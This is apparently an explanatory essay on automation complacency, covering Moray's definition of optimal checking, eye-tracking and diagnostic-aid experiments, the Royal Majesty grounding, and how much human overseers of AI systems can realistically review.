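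However, a drop in looking does not by itself show complacency in Moray's sense, because an optimal controller with other work should look at the radar less often if the aid finds most conflicts. Researchers could compare the controllers who missed the conflict with those who caught it. If both groups had cut back equally, timing would be the most likely reason only some caught it. If those who caught it had cut back less, the two groups were following different policies. To decide which policy was right, a researcher would have to calculate how often a controller with that aid should look at the radar.

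## Experiments that compared checking with a norm

Moray and Inagaki asked researchers to specify optimal behaviour before diagnosing complacency, and two groups later compared people's checking with a norm. In Toronto, Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 gauge experiment with an eye tracker and calculated how often the participants should have looked at the gauges. In Berlin, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues recorded which readings people consulted before accepting a computer's diagnosis of a fault, and compared them with the readings needed to verify the diagnosis completely.

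### The gauge experiment with an eye tracker

For the replication, Bagheri and Jamieson recruited 24 people who had never used the simulation and assigned six to each of four groups. For two groups, the automation's reliability was constant, either high or low, as in 1993. For the other two, it alternated between the same levels, starting high for one group and low for the other. The eye tracker recorded gaze 30 times a second over twelve ten-minute blocks. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own ability at each task.

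As in the 1993 study, people with constant, highly reliable automation caught the smallest share of failures. They also did worse than the variable groups when Bagheri and Jamieson compared only the blocks in which both had highly reliable automation, so the rarity of failures in the current block cannot explain the whole gap. Unlike in 1993, the group with constant low reliability did about as well as the variable groups. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original because some details of the original procedure were not readily available.

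This new difference between the two constant groups supports the view that participants checked optimally. Optimal operators would show it if every miss carried the same penalty, and it was absent from the 1993 results. Optimal operators in the variable groups would also check more than those in the constant high-reliability group, even during a reliable block, because nothing on the screen showed which kind of block was under way. The automation failed 4.5 times per block on average for the variable groups and only twice for the constant high-reliability group.

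Eye tracking showed that the constant high-reliability group left longer gaps between looks at the gauges than any other group. Parasuraman and colleagues had noticed no systematic difference between groups in 1993, but they had watched participants' eyes only informally, on video. Longer gaps were associated with lower detection (correlation −0.57), so differences in the gaps account for about a third of the variation in detection. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because each block had only two failures, which makes the detection scores coarse.

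The gaps in the constant high-reliability group grew over the first three blocks, then shrank towards those of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which researchers expect to develop over long experience with reliable automation. If they had stopped after the first half-hour session, they would have seen only the growth.

Trust ratings did not differ between the groups, but the test had a power of only 0.3, so it would probably have missed a real difference. Across all participants, those with higher trust left longer gaps between checks and detected fewer failures. The constant high-reliability group also had the least confidence in its own monitoring, though this result narrowly missed significance.

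Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that low confidence could explain why the gaps shrank. These participants knew that the automation was imperfect, saw few failures, and got no message when they missed one. They may have suspected that they were missing some and begun to look more often. Someone else with the same experience might conclude that the automation rarely failed and look less often, as in the downward spiral described earlier.

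### How often they should have looked

The replication showed which group looked least, but it did not show whether that group looked too little. To find out, Bagheri and Jamieson built the cost model in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*.

The model allows one look at a time. Moray had put the shortest look for experienced operators at half a second. Since the participants were novices, Bagheri and Jamieson allowed a full second, which leaves at most 60 looks a minute for the gauges, the tracking window and the fuel display. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the numbers of looks per second at these three displays, then

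*x* + *y* + *z* ≤ 1.

Each display has a penalty between 0 and 1 that depends only on how often the operator looks at it. For the gauges, the penalty is the share of automation failures the operator misses. For tracking, it is the share of time the aircraft is outside the target area, and for fuel, the share of time the level is outside its limits. The penalty is 1 if the operator never looks at the display and 0 if the operator looks at it every second.

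Between those extremes the cost follows an S-shaped curve. It is nearly flat at very low rates, where an occasional extra look hardly helps, and nearly flat again at high rates, where the operator already performs almost perfectly. The total to minimise is the sum of the three costs:

*C*<sub>gauges</sub>(*x*) + *C*<sub>tracking</sub>(*y*) + *C*<sub>fuel</sub>(*z*).

Bagheri and Jamieson fitted the curves to their metronome tests, using three looking rates for each display. Five operators tracked for five minutes at each rate, and three operators managed the fuel for four ten-minute blocks at each rate. For the gauges, the researchers ran one test for each possible starting second and averaged the results. A look every ten seconds, for instance, required ten tests. They then found the division of looks with the lowest total cost.

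| Reliability of the automation | Look at the gauges every | Look at tracking every | Look at fuel every |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (87.5%) | 4.3 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Low (56.25%) | 4.4 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 8.5 seconds |

The tiny difference for the gauges comes from fitting the two curves to separate data. It runs against Moray's premise, since the more reliable automation gets slightly more looks.

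### Why reliability drops out

Moray's premise that rarer failures deserve fewer checks fails in this model because the model penalizes the share of failures missed rather than the number missed. Failures come at random and each stays visible for ten seconds, so a given looking rate catches the same share of them whether a block contains two or seven. The best looking rate therefore does not depend on how many failures there are.

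Oddly, this choice makes a single miss add 3.5 times as much to the cost when the automation is more reliable. Missing one of the two failures in a block with highly reliable automation adds 0.5, while missing one of seven with less reliable automation adds 0.14. The larger penalty exactly offsets the rarity of failures in the more reliable automation.

If each miss instead carries a fixed penalty, Moray's premise holds again. The next table applies the earlier model, in which checks happen at random moments, to the ten-second gauge faults. It assumes that 14 looks a minute, about the rate Bagheri and Jamieson recommend, is optimal for the low-reliability group.

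| Group | Failures per 10 minutes | Best looks per minute if missing every failure costs the same in all groups | Best looks per minute if each miss costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, low reliability | 7 | 14 (misses 10%) | 14 (misses 10%) |
| Variable | 4.5 on average | 14 (misses 10%) | 11 (misses 15%) |
| Constant, high reliability | 2 | 14 (misses 10%) | 6 (misses 34%) |

A participant with the most reliable automation who looked six times a minute and missed a third of the failures would be eutactic under the second rule but complacent under the first.

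Bagheri and Jamieson based their rule on the instruction that told participants the three tasks were equally important, which they took to mean that complete failure at any one of them was equally bad. That is a fair reading, since the instruction didn't specify how bad a single miss was. But the rule would be strange for an airline. If one autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours and another once in 10,000, the rule would count a crash caused by the second as ten times worse.

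Bagheri and Jamieson also point out that an operator who followed the optimal strategy would catch nearly all the malfunctions without any automation, so they doubt that the task needs automating. They suggest that less reliable automation might even be preferable, because it rewards people for looking. At the optimal rate, a participant looks at the gauges about 140 times in ten minutes. Roughly one look in 20 would find a new failure with the less reliable automation, compared with one in 70 with the more reliable automation, where the participant would mostly be looking "for nothing", as they put it.

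The model leaves out the effort and boredom of those unsuccessful looks, so its optimal rate can be one look every 4.3 seconds. Each failure lasts ten seconds, so an optimal operator looks at least twice during every failure.

Under Bagheri and Jamieson's norm, an optimal operator would miss hardly any failures in this task, so Moray and Inagaki's argument that even optimal checking can miss failures does not explain a high miss rate. Someone who missed many failures either looked too rarely or looked without taking in what was there.

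### Were the participants complacent?

The constant high-reliability group's pattern of looking had the highest cost of the four groups. Its cost was significantly above the minimum, as were those of the constant low-reliability group and the variable group that started high. In every group, people tended to look at the tracking window less, and the fuel display more, than was optimal under the model.

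The extra looks at the fuel may reflect a fault in the norm. The model ignores actions such as switching on a pump, after which an operator has good reason to keep looking until the level responds. The researchers acknowledge this and also report that results varied widely in their fuel tests, where performance depended heavily on each operator's strategy. The model also assumes that people never look away from the displays, but the participants had to glance at the keyboard. Nobody could have reached the calculated minimum, so Bagheri and Jamieson treat it as a reference point, not a target.

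The comparison is clearer for the gauge cost alone, which was well above the optimum in the constant high-reliability group but not significantly different from it in the variable groups. By this norm and Moray's definition, the first group was complacent and the variable groups were roughly eutactic.

Bagheri and Jamieson nevertheless rejected complacency as the explanation. After the third block, the constant high-reliability group's monitoring became less costly, and by the eighth it was comparable to the other groups'. They argued that complacency would have grown with experience.

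Moray's definition has no such condition, so a person who looks too rarely for an hour and often enough afterwards was complacent for that hour. The improvement may also be partly chance. The overall change in cost from block to block was not significant (p = 0.09), and the group had only six people. The test comparing that group with the optimum seems to have used 46 observations, so it must have treated several blocks from each person as independent. That makes the group's excess cost look more certain than it is.

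The safest conclusion is that people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable checked it less than the others did, especially early on. Whether they checked too little depends on whether a miss is more serious when failures are rare.

### Verifying a diagnosis

Manzey's group in Berlin used a simulated life-support system for a space station. It ran by itself until a fault occurred and participants had to intervene. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. Before accepting a diagnosis, participants could call up raw readings such as tank levels and flow rates, and the program logged which ones they checked.

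With this arrangement, the experimenters knew which readings were needed to confirm or refute each diagnosis. They could use that set as the norm and compare it with the readings a participant consulted, without estimating a bandwidth or fitting cost curves.

Moray and Inagaki's argument also applies differently in this task. A gauge fault disappeared after ten seconds, but a participant deciding whether to accept a diagnosis could look up the evidence against it. Bad timing is therefore a poor explanation for a commission error, which here means carrying out a repair that the aid wrongly recommended. The error could still be defended on the grounds that consulting more readings was not worth the time.

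Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the first experiment in 2008, with 24 participants. One group saw the aid fail during training, and the other was only told that it could fail. Both groups consulted fewer readings than complete verification required, though the group that had seen failures came closer. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it. These five had generally checked its recommendations less thoroughly than the other participants had.

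*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a follow-up by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, tested a different kind of failure, in which the aid does not announce a fault. During training, the 24 participants either experienced such failures or were only told that they could happen. Those who experienced them later monitored the alarm function more closely and missed fewer unannounced faults, but they checked diagnoses no more thoroughly and followed wrong ones just as often.

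### The claim that a rational strategy is ruled out

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey used the Berlin work to answer Moray. They accepted that monitoring is complacent only when it falls below some standard. The Berlin participants had consulted fewer readings than the standard required, so Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that a rational strategy "can be ruled out" as an explanation.

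That conclusion does not follow from the norm. Participants were instructed to verify every diagnosis completely, so the comparison shows that they did not fully follow instructions. It does not show whether complete verification was worth the time and effort. The norm doesn't specify how much time and effort it takes to consult a reading or how likely the aid is to be wrong, and the optimal amount of verification can't be calculated without knowing both.

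A small illustrative model shows how much these omissions matter. Suppose that five readings bear on a diagnosis and that, if the diagnosis is wrong, each has an even chance of exposing it, independently of the others. Each reading costs 1 to consult, and following a wrong diagnosis costs 500. If the aid is wrong with probability *p* and the operator plans to consult *n* readings, the expected cost per diagnosis is

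*n* + 500*p*(½)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| How often the aid is wrong | Best number of readings, out of five | Wrong diagnoses that the operator still follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 3% |
| 1 in 50 | 3 | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 100% |

The Berlin norm would require five readings in every row, which is optimal only in the first. An operator who consulted three readings would be complacent by the Berlin norm in every row, but by Moray's definition would be eutactic in the second row and sceptical in the third.

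The model can overrate an operator's checking because it treats the readings as independent. The order of checks can matter as much as their number, because if one reading exposed every wrong diagnosis, checking it would be enough, and an operator who read four others instead would have wasted their time.

The effect of training fits a rational strategy at least as well as complacency. People who have seen an aid give wrong diagnoses have reason to think it errs more often than they had assumed, and according to the table, a higher error rate justifies consulting more readings. The narrower effect in the follow-up also makes sense, because an alarm's failure to sound is evidence about the alarm but may reveal little about the accuracy of the diagnoses that do appear.

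Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) later found, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, that failures of the aid had a stronger effect on people than experience of its working reliably. A careful learner would also respond more strongly to failures, so this result need not be evidence of bias. Suppose someone expects the aid to be wrong once in ten times and gives that guess the weight of ten past diagnoses. A correct diagnosis then lowers the estimate from 10% to about 9%, while a wrong one raises it to about 18%.

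These results do not prove that the participants checked optimally. They may have skipped readings because they found them tedious or had not thought about the aid's error rate at all. Five people followed a wrong diagnosis after checking relatively little. If the designers of a real life-support system considered that mistake very serious, those five almost certainly checked too little. But the experiment did not specify how serious the mistake was, so its results cannot rule out a rational strategy.

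Reichenbach and colleagues tested people on a similar task by day and again at night, after more than 20 hours awake. When tired, participants were more careful with the aid but did worse on a secondary task, so they seem to have moved effort from one task to the other. If so, rested people check less because they choose to put their effort elsewhere, since tired people managed to check more. That choice could be rational or careless.

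To rule out a rational strategy, an experimenter would have to pay participants for good performance on every task, charge them for each mistake, and tell them how often the aid errs. This would fix the optimal number of readings in advance, as in Sheridan and Rouse's sampling experiment. If participants still consulted fewer readings than the optimal number, the payoffs could not justify it.

### Looking without noticing

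Researchers who count looks or readings assume that people take in what they look at, but several experiments suggest that people sometimes do not. In 1997 Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the tracking task, so that participants no longer had to look away from one to see the other. Participants still monitored the automation poorly, so eye movements alone can hardly explain the misses.

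The Berlin group found the same problem with diagnoses. In a 2008 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, some participants followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had met the norm of complete verification and had consulted the readings that contradicted it.

Manzey and colleagues later distinguished three routes to a commission error. A person may stop checking before reaching the reading that contradicts the aid, look at that reading without processing it, or notice the contradiction but discount it, perhaps by deciding that the reading is faulty. A log of the readings consulted shows the first route but cannot distinguish the other two, although one involves a lapse of attention and the other a judgement about the evidence.

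Something similar may have happened in the Toronto experiment. By the eighth block, the constant high-reliability group was looking at the gauges about as efficiently as the other groups, but its detection rate stayed significantly lower across the experiment. These participants may have resumed looking without fully resuming the search for faults. The evidence for this is thin, because the group's six participants faced only two failures each per block, twelve in all, so a few chance misses would noticeably lower the group's detection rate.

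The cost model could not have detected such lapses, because Bagheri and Jamieson calculated each participant's cost from looking rates, and the curves came from operators who were deliberately looking for faults in time with a metronome. Someone who looked absently at the gauges every four seconds would have had an almost perfect score while missing many failures.

The problem has become more practical as eye trackers have moved from laboratories into pilot training. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman (2023) report that commercial aviation trainers have turned to eye tracking as a primary way to evaluate monitoring, partly because the equipment has become easier to use in realistic settings. They think it can be useful but caution against inferring too much about awareness from it. If a pilot's gaze crosses the altimeter, the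 pilot could have read the altitude, but a correct answer when asked for the altitude a moment later would be better evidence that they did.

Moray's categories do not distinguish a pilot who looks at the optimal rate but takes in nothing from one who looks at the same rate and reads every value. Both are eutactic by the definition. The first pilot is not complacent in Moray's sense, but the unavoidable gaps between optimal checks do not explain that pilot's misses either. An investigator therefore needs to know both how often the operator looked and what the operator took in.

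### Changing the cost of a check

The Toronto and Berlin experiments changed how often the automation failed or what people knew about its failures. Another way to test whether people check sensibly is to change how much each check interferes with their other work. A sensible operator should check less when checks interfere more, even if the automation is no more reliable.

*Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) describes earlier research in which participants looked less often at an automated monitoring task when the tracking task in a flight simulator became harder. They also reported less trust in the automation. This is some evidence that trust alone does not determine how often people look, because lower trust should have led to more looking. The extra demands of tracking explain the drop better, because looking away harms tracking more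 when the target is harder to hold.

The drop is in the direction Moray's account predicts. Whether it was the right size depends on how much each look at the gauges worsened tracking, and on how serious a missed failure was compared with a tracking error.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea with advice from an AI in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Their five studies had 731 participants in all. In the main task, people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers counted agreement with a wrong answer as overreliance. They proposed that people decide whether checking an answer is worth the effort, whereas other researchers had attributed overreliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

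The researchers varied the effort of checking the AI's answer by changing the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation that accompanied the answer. An explanation helps people check only if following it is easier than solving the maze from scratch, and it saves little effort when the maze is easy. Both kinds of difficulty affected overreliance, as did the money participants could earn by being right. The researchers suggested that earlier experiments may have found no benefit from explanations because those explanations did not make checking much easier.

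These results make it harder to treat every accepted error as a sign of complacency, since the same sort of person accepts more or fewer errors as the effort and reward change. But someone can correctly check less when checking takes more effort and still be complacent, by checking too little at every level of effort. For example, a person who should consult five readings when they are easy to get and three when they are hard to get, but consults three and one, is responding to effort and is complacent in both cases.

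An older laboratory study compared the intervals people chose between samples with the best intervals calculated from an optimal decision model. The two generally differed significantly, by amounts and in directions that depended on the conditions. But everyone who only monitored the process tended to wait longer between samples when the optimal interval was longer. When people also had to control the process, only three of the eight showed this tendency.

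## Blaming operators and designing for missed checks

Moray and Inagaki objected that the word "complacent" blames the operator for what may be a fault in the design. This matters when a company decides how to respond to a missed failure. Suppose that even an operator who checks at the optimal rate misses half of all failures in some control room. If the company dismisses an operator for missing one, the replacement will miss half of them too. A clearer display could help everyone who works there, but the company has little reason to pay for one if it blames the miss on a careless operator.

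The 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a hard case for this argument. The navigation system had serious design faults, but the failure lasted more than a day, which gave the officers many chances to notice it.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose within about an hour. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates, so it no longer corrected for wind and current, which pushed the ship off its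 track by about half a mile an hour. At 10.25 the next evening the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

When the receiver lost the satellite signal, it chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and then showed the letters SOL and DR on its small screen. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers normally sat. It had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not used that connection. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark.

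The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and had an alarm that sounded if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. The alarm had usually sounded during earlier, brief losses of GPS. This time both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. The NTSB thought the officers had come to depend on this alarm instead of reading the receiver's status, a pattern that Wiener and his colleague Curry had called "primary/backup inversion".

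The officers had other ways to discover the error, including Loran-C, a radio navigation system that uses stations on land.

| Sign of trouble | How long it was available | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chirps from the receiver | One second | The officers were probably too far away to hear them |
| SOL and DR on the receiver's screen | About 33 hours | Every watch officer testified that he did not see them |
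| Gap between the GPS and Loran-C positions | Growing during the voyage, to at least 15 miles | The NTSB found that nobody was deliberately comparing the two |
| Unfamiliar red lights on Nantucket | Nearly two hours | Lookouts reported them, and the second officer took no action |
| Shallow water under the ship | Perhaps 40 minutes | The depth alarm was still on its harbour setting of 0 metres |
| No sign of an expected buoy | About 40 minutes | The second officer told the captain that he had seen it |

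The chief officer's mistake is easier to excuse than the second officer's. Earlier that evening, the chief officer had taken a radar target for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, well to the west, but it appeared at about the time, bearing and distance he expected. The second officer had no such target to mislead him about the next buoy. He testified that he reported seeing it because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have failed to pick it up.

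The NTSB named four probable causes: the watch officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, flaws in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It also concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had been properly integrated with the people using it. The word "complacency" appears in the report only in the title of the 1993 gauge study, which the NTSB cites as evidence that people are poor monitors of automation.

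### Were the officers checking too little?

To decide whether the officers were complacent in Moray's sense, an investigator would need to know how often failures occur, how long a failure stays visible, the time and attention a check takes, and the harm a missed failure could do. The NTSB's report has some information on each.

The failure rate was evidently low. The NTSB described the system as highly reliable, and the GPS losses the crew remembered generally lasted a few minutes, so an officer could reasonably have thought a day-long failure very unlikely.

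Comparing the GPS and Loran-C positions would have taken little time, because the officers already went to the chart room every hour to copy the GPS position onto the chart, and the Loran-C receiver was there too. Suppose the comparison takes a minute and an officer's time is worth $1 a minute. Suppose also that GPS fails like this on one passage in 10,000, and that other safeguards prevent a grounding in 99 of every 100 such cases. If a grounding costs $7 million, one comparison before approaching land saves $7 on average, before counting any danger to the passengers. All these figures except the $7 million are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of seven before skipping the comparison became the better policy.

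The period when the screen showed SOL and DR reflects worst on the officers. The ship's speed record has hourly entries from 3 p.m. on the first day to 10 p.m. on the second, based on positions from the GPS receiver, so the officers read the screen 32 times in that period. If an officer had only a one-in-ten chance of noticing the letters each time, independently of the other times, the chance of missing them all 32 times would be about 3%.

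The readings were hardly independent, though. The letters were much smaller than the position, and the officers had often seen them during harmless interruptions, so whatever led an officer to overlook them once probably did so again. On this explanation the design was still at fault, but for a different reason than the gaps between checks that Moray and Inagaki describe. Their argument fits the one-second chirp well, since an officer had to be near the receiver at that moment to hear it, but it cannot explain why several people looked at the same screen for a day and a half without noticing the letters.

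The officers' written duties do not settle whether they were to blame. A company circular required them to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how. An officer could have complied by reading the GPS position twice an hour, or even every minute, without ever testing whether the GPS was working. The hourly plots had the same weakness, because they compared the GPS with a map display that used the same GPS data. The officers needed an independent source of position more than they needed to check more often.

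Other instructions were clearer, such as the bridge guide's rule that officers call the captain if they failed to sight a navigation mark when expected or sighted land unexpectedly. The second officer did not call the captain when he failed to sight a mark, and he misled the captain about it, so the design of the GPS receiver does not excuse him. The failure to compare the GPS position with Loran-C is different, because the whole bridge worked without that check, and the captain did not ask for it either.

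### The dispute over the word

In a 2004 paper, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called complacency a "folk model", meaning a familiar label that seems to explain behaviour without doing so. They objected that writers replace it with other labels instead of breaking it down into measurable parts. They also thought such explanations were almost impossible to disprove. If the evidence of an operator's complacency is that they missed a failure, complacency cannot also explain the miss.

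In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied that trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you) are scientific concepts backed by a large body of experiments. Researchers can measure each one through behaviour, physiology or questionnaires, separately from how well a person performs. This defends those three concepts well, but it defends complacency only if researchers also measure complacency separately from performance.

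The NTSB's finding of overreliance partly meets this requirement. The second officer's explanation for reporting a buoy he had not seen is evidence that he trusted the GPS over what was outside the window. Inferring overreliance only from the officers' failure to see SOL and DR would be circular. Moray's definition also avoids this circularity because an investigator can count checks without knowing whether the operator missed anything, although judging that count still depends on the costs assumed.

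In a 2012 conference paper quoted by Aerossurance, safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposed dropping the label and instead asking how people perceive risk and how much of it they tolerate. Someone may fail to take precautions because they do not see the danger, or because they see it and consider it acceptable. She added that experience can make people feel safer and so take greater risks.

This is more useful than calling the operator complacent because the two explanations call for different remedies. An operator who underestimates the failure rate needs better information. One who knows the rate but thinks the risk is worth taking may be responding to workload or pressure from the employer, and more information will not change that.

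Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch considered her approach in a study of track workers who had nearly been hit by trains. In one near miss close to Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back to its work site after lunch while trains were still running. They had walked the other way safely earlier and assumed they would be safe again. The team agreed that complacency had been a factor, but by their account, they had misjudged the risk because of one lucky walk. The branch also classified track worker accidents and incidents since 2005, and "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, appearing in 75% of them. Aerossurance cautions that this figure depends on how consistently the classifiers used the category, and that some may have used it as a convenient label.

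Innes-Jones's terms still place the explanation in the operator's mind. An officer on the Royal Majesty perceived little risk partly because his screen showed the ship exactly on its track. A description of his risk perception that left out the screen would miss the part that is easiest to change.

### Reducing misses by design

If optimal checking still misses some failures, designers can reduce the misses by changing the conditions that make those misses optimal. The table uses the random-check model from earlier to estimate how much different changes might help. It assumes that automation fails once in 1,000 minutes, each failure is visible for one minute, and the penalty is 1 for a check and 10,000 for a miss. The operator checks at the optimal rate in every row except the second. Alarms add no penalty and never sound falsely.

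| Change | Checks per minute | Share of all failures missed | Cost of checks and misses per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 10% | 3.3 |
| Operator persuaded to check twice as often | 4.6 | 1% | 4.7 |
| Failures stay visible for ten minutes | 0.5 | 1% | 0.6 |
| Each check costs a tenth as much | 4.6 | 1% | 0.6 |
| Alarm announces 90% of failures | 0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Alarm announces 99% of failures | 0 | 1% | 0.1 |

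Persuading the operator to check more often works as long as the operator keeps it up, but the extra checks take more from other work than they save by catching failures. Making failures last longer reduces misses by the same amount and lets the operator check less. Real exhortation probably does worse than the second row shows because its effect fades. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is "theoretically impossible" for people. Exhortation makes more sense when the operator has been checking less often than is optimal, but the operator still has to believe the reasons for it.

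In the fifth row, the alarm catches 90% of failures. This leaves so few for the operator to find that checking is no longer worthwhile, so the operator stops and misses all the rest. The alarm saves effort, but the total number of misses is the same as without it. An operator who relies on the alarm this way can look much like the officers of the Royal Majesty, though relying on it is the best policy in the model. To reduce misses, the alarm has to catch a larger share of failures than the operator did without it, including failures that disable the alarm's usual source of information.

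Several of the NTSB's recommendations follow this approach. It wanted alarms for critical faults to sound until someone silenced them, rather than for one second. It wanted navigation systems to compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew to any discrepancy. It also concluded that the status of critical equipment should be visible from the central console, which would make each check easier. STN Atlas had warned in its own manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a faultless system, and suggested automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

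Automated supervision also fails sometimes, and someone must notice when it does. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can expand the problems with its human operator, since designers often leave that person responsible for abnormal conditions. In medicine, *Existing Knowledge of Medication Error Must Be Better Translated* describes how two influential reports in 2000, one American and one British, called for redesigning error-prone equipment and procedures instead of urging staff to be more careful or blaming them afterwards.

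Training can still help if it changes what operators know, as it did for the Berlin participants who saw an aid fail. The NTSB likewise asked for formal training in how the ship's equipment worked, because officers who had learned on the job during routine voyages had little experience of malfunctions.

### Human overseers of AI

Some rules for artificial intelligence also depend on a person noticing failures. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, disregard or override its output, stop it, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

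Much of this fits Moray and Inagaki's advice, because it makes oversight depend on design as well as on the overseer's diligence. The part about awareness is closer to urging overseers to be careful, since an overseer can understand automation bias and still lack the time to check. The article does not specify a general checking rate or what share of errors an overseer may miss, so it leaves open how much oversight counts as effective.

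Suppose a bank's AI makes 200 loan recommendations a day, of which two are wrong. A proper review takes 12 minutes, so the one employee overseeing the AI can review 40 recommendations in an eight-hour day, or 20%. If they choose cases at random and catch every error they review, they will miss 80% of the errors on average, even though they worked the whole day.

Software engineers also have more to check than they have time for. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a post on the software blog Surfing Complexity, estimates that engineers could not read all the output of Anthropic's AI model Claude even if they worked every hour of the week. It also quotes an engineer's complaint that AI agents ask for human attention without showing how urgent each request is. The engineer compares them to someone who wants a juice box opened but sounds as worried as someone with a bleeding finger.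 Such requests are a kind of alarm, but they cannot help an overseer decide what to look at first.

If the software set out the evidence so that each review took 2.4 minutes, the employee could check all 200 cases. If the bank gave refused applicants a month to ask for reconsideration, there would be more time to correct some errors. The software could also flag its least certain recommendations. If the 40 least certain contained half of the errors, reviewing only those would cut the share missed from 80% to 50%.

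Flagging doesn't catch errors the software makes confidently. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching*, a trade press article, points out that staff hear about false alarms and fix them, while a real case that a trusted system misses leaves no record to review. It argues that improving the model can therefore make complacency worse. The cost model also predicts less checking, but as a sensible response to fewer errors. The bank could estimate how many confident errors get through by having someone review a random sample of unflagged cases.

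Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. If each verifier misses 10% of false matches independently, together they will miss 1%. If both judge from the same blurred photograph, they may make the same mistakes and miss nearly 10%. The officers of the Royal Majesty had the same problem when they plotted the ship's course, one after another, from the same GPS receiver.

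A named overseer is also an obvious person to blame when an AI system's error does harm. In the bank example, anyone could have calculated before the first loan decision that the employee would miss four errors in five. If the bank kept that calculation and a record of which cases the employee reviewed, an investigator could tell whether the employee neglected the work or the bank assigned more of it than one person could do.
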